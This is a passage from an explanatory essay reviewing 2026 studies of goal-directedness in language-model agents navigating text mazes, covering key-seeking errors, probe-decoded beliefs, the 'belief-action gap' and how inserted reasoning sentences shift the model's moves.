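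In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small downloadable OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in text mazes one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger and more obstructed mazes, so a wrong turn might only mean that the maze was hard. But in mazes with a key and no door to unlock, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

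The agent may have wanted the key, suspected it would need one, or followed a habit from stories and games in which keys are useful. An inverse planning program that considered only the goal square would classify these moves as noise. We could test whether the agent suspected it would need a key by stating in the prompt that the maze has no doors. If it still went for the key, a mistaken belief would be a less likely reason.

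Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure beliefs and values separately in the same model. They trained probes on the model's activations to decode its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key, and whether a door was open. They inferred how much it valued each state from its moves, assuming noisy rationality with β = 1 and a lookahead of one move. Then they checked whether each move was the best one given the decoded beliefs and inferred values.

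Suppose the decoded belief puts the agent in square A with probability 0.7 and in square B with probability 0.3. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 1 from either. Moving up has an expected value of 1.4, so an agent that moves right loses 0.4 in expected value. Okcu and colleagues call this loss the belief-action gap. An agent that learned which square it was in before moving could expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, which is 0.3 more than it could expect from moving up without knowing.

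They made these calculations for 3,194 decisions, both for the move the model made after reasoning in writing and for the one it made when forced to answer at once:

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. Both conclusions are open to doubt. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get about 25%. So the larger gap, found without reasoning, measures departures from values that barely explained the model's moves. The prompt also showed the model the whole maze, including its own position, so if the probes gave uncertain estimates of that position, the uncertainty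 may well have come from the probes rather than the model. Okcu and colleagues also caution that what a probe can decode isn't necessarily what the model believes.

Their other experiments don't depend on the inferred values. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move, and at some of these points also asked it six questions about the current state of the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. Unlike Omar, who turned back because he had seen something new, this model mostly changed its plans while its reported beliefs stayed equally accurate.

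The researchers also added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The switch could be reasonable if the model treats its own earlier reasoning as good evidence about which move is best. In that case, the model's belief about the moves changed, and none of the six questions would have detected that change.

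None of these studies infers a language model's beliefs and goals together from its path alone, as the food-truck program did for the student Omar. To try this, researchers would have to hide part of the maze so that the agent could have false expectations about it. Arghal and colleagues avoided hidden mazes because language models, including the leading ones they tried, did badly in them and often doubled back for no reason. Turning back was the most informative thing Omar did, so an observer using the same program on such an agent would mistake its aimless reversals for disappointment.
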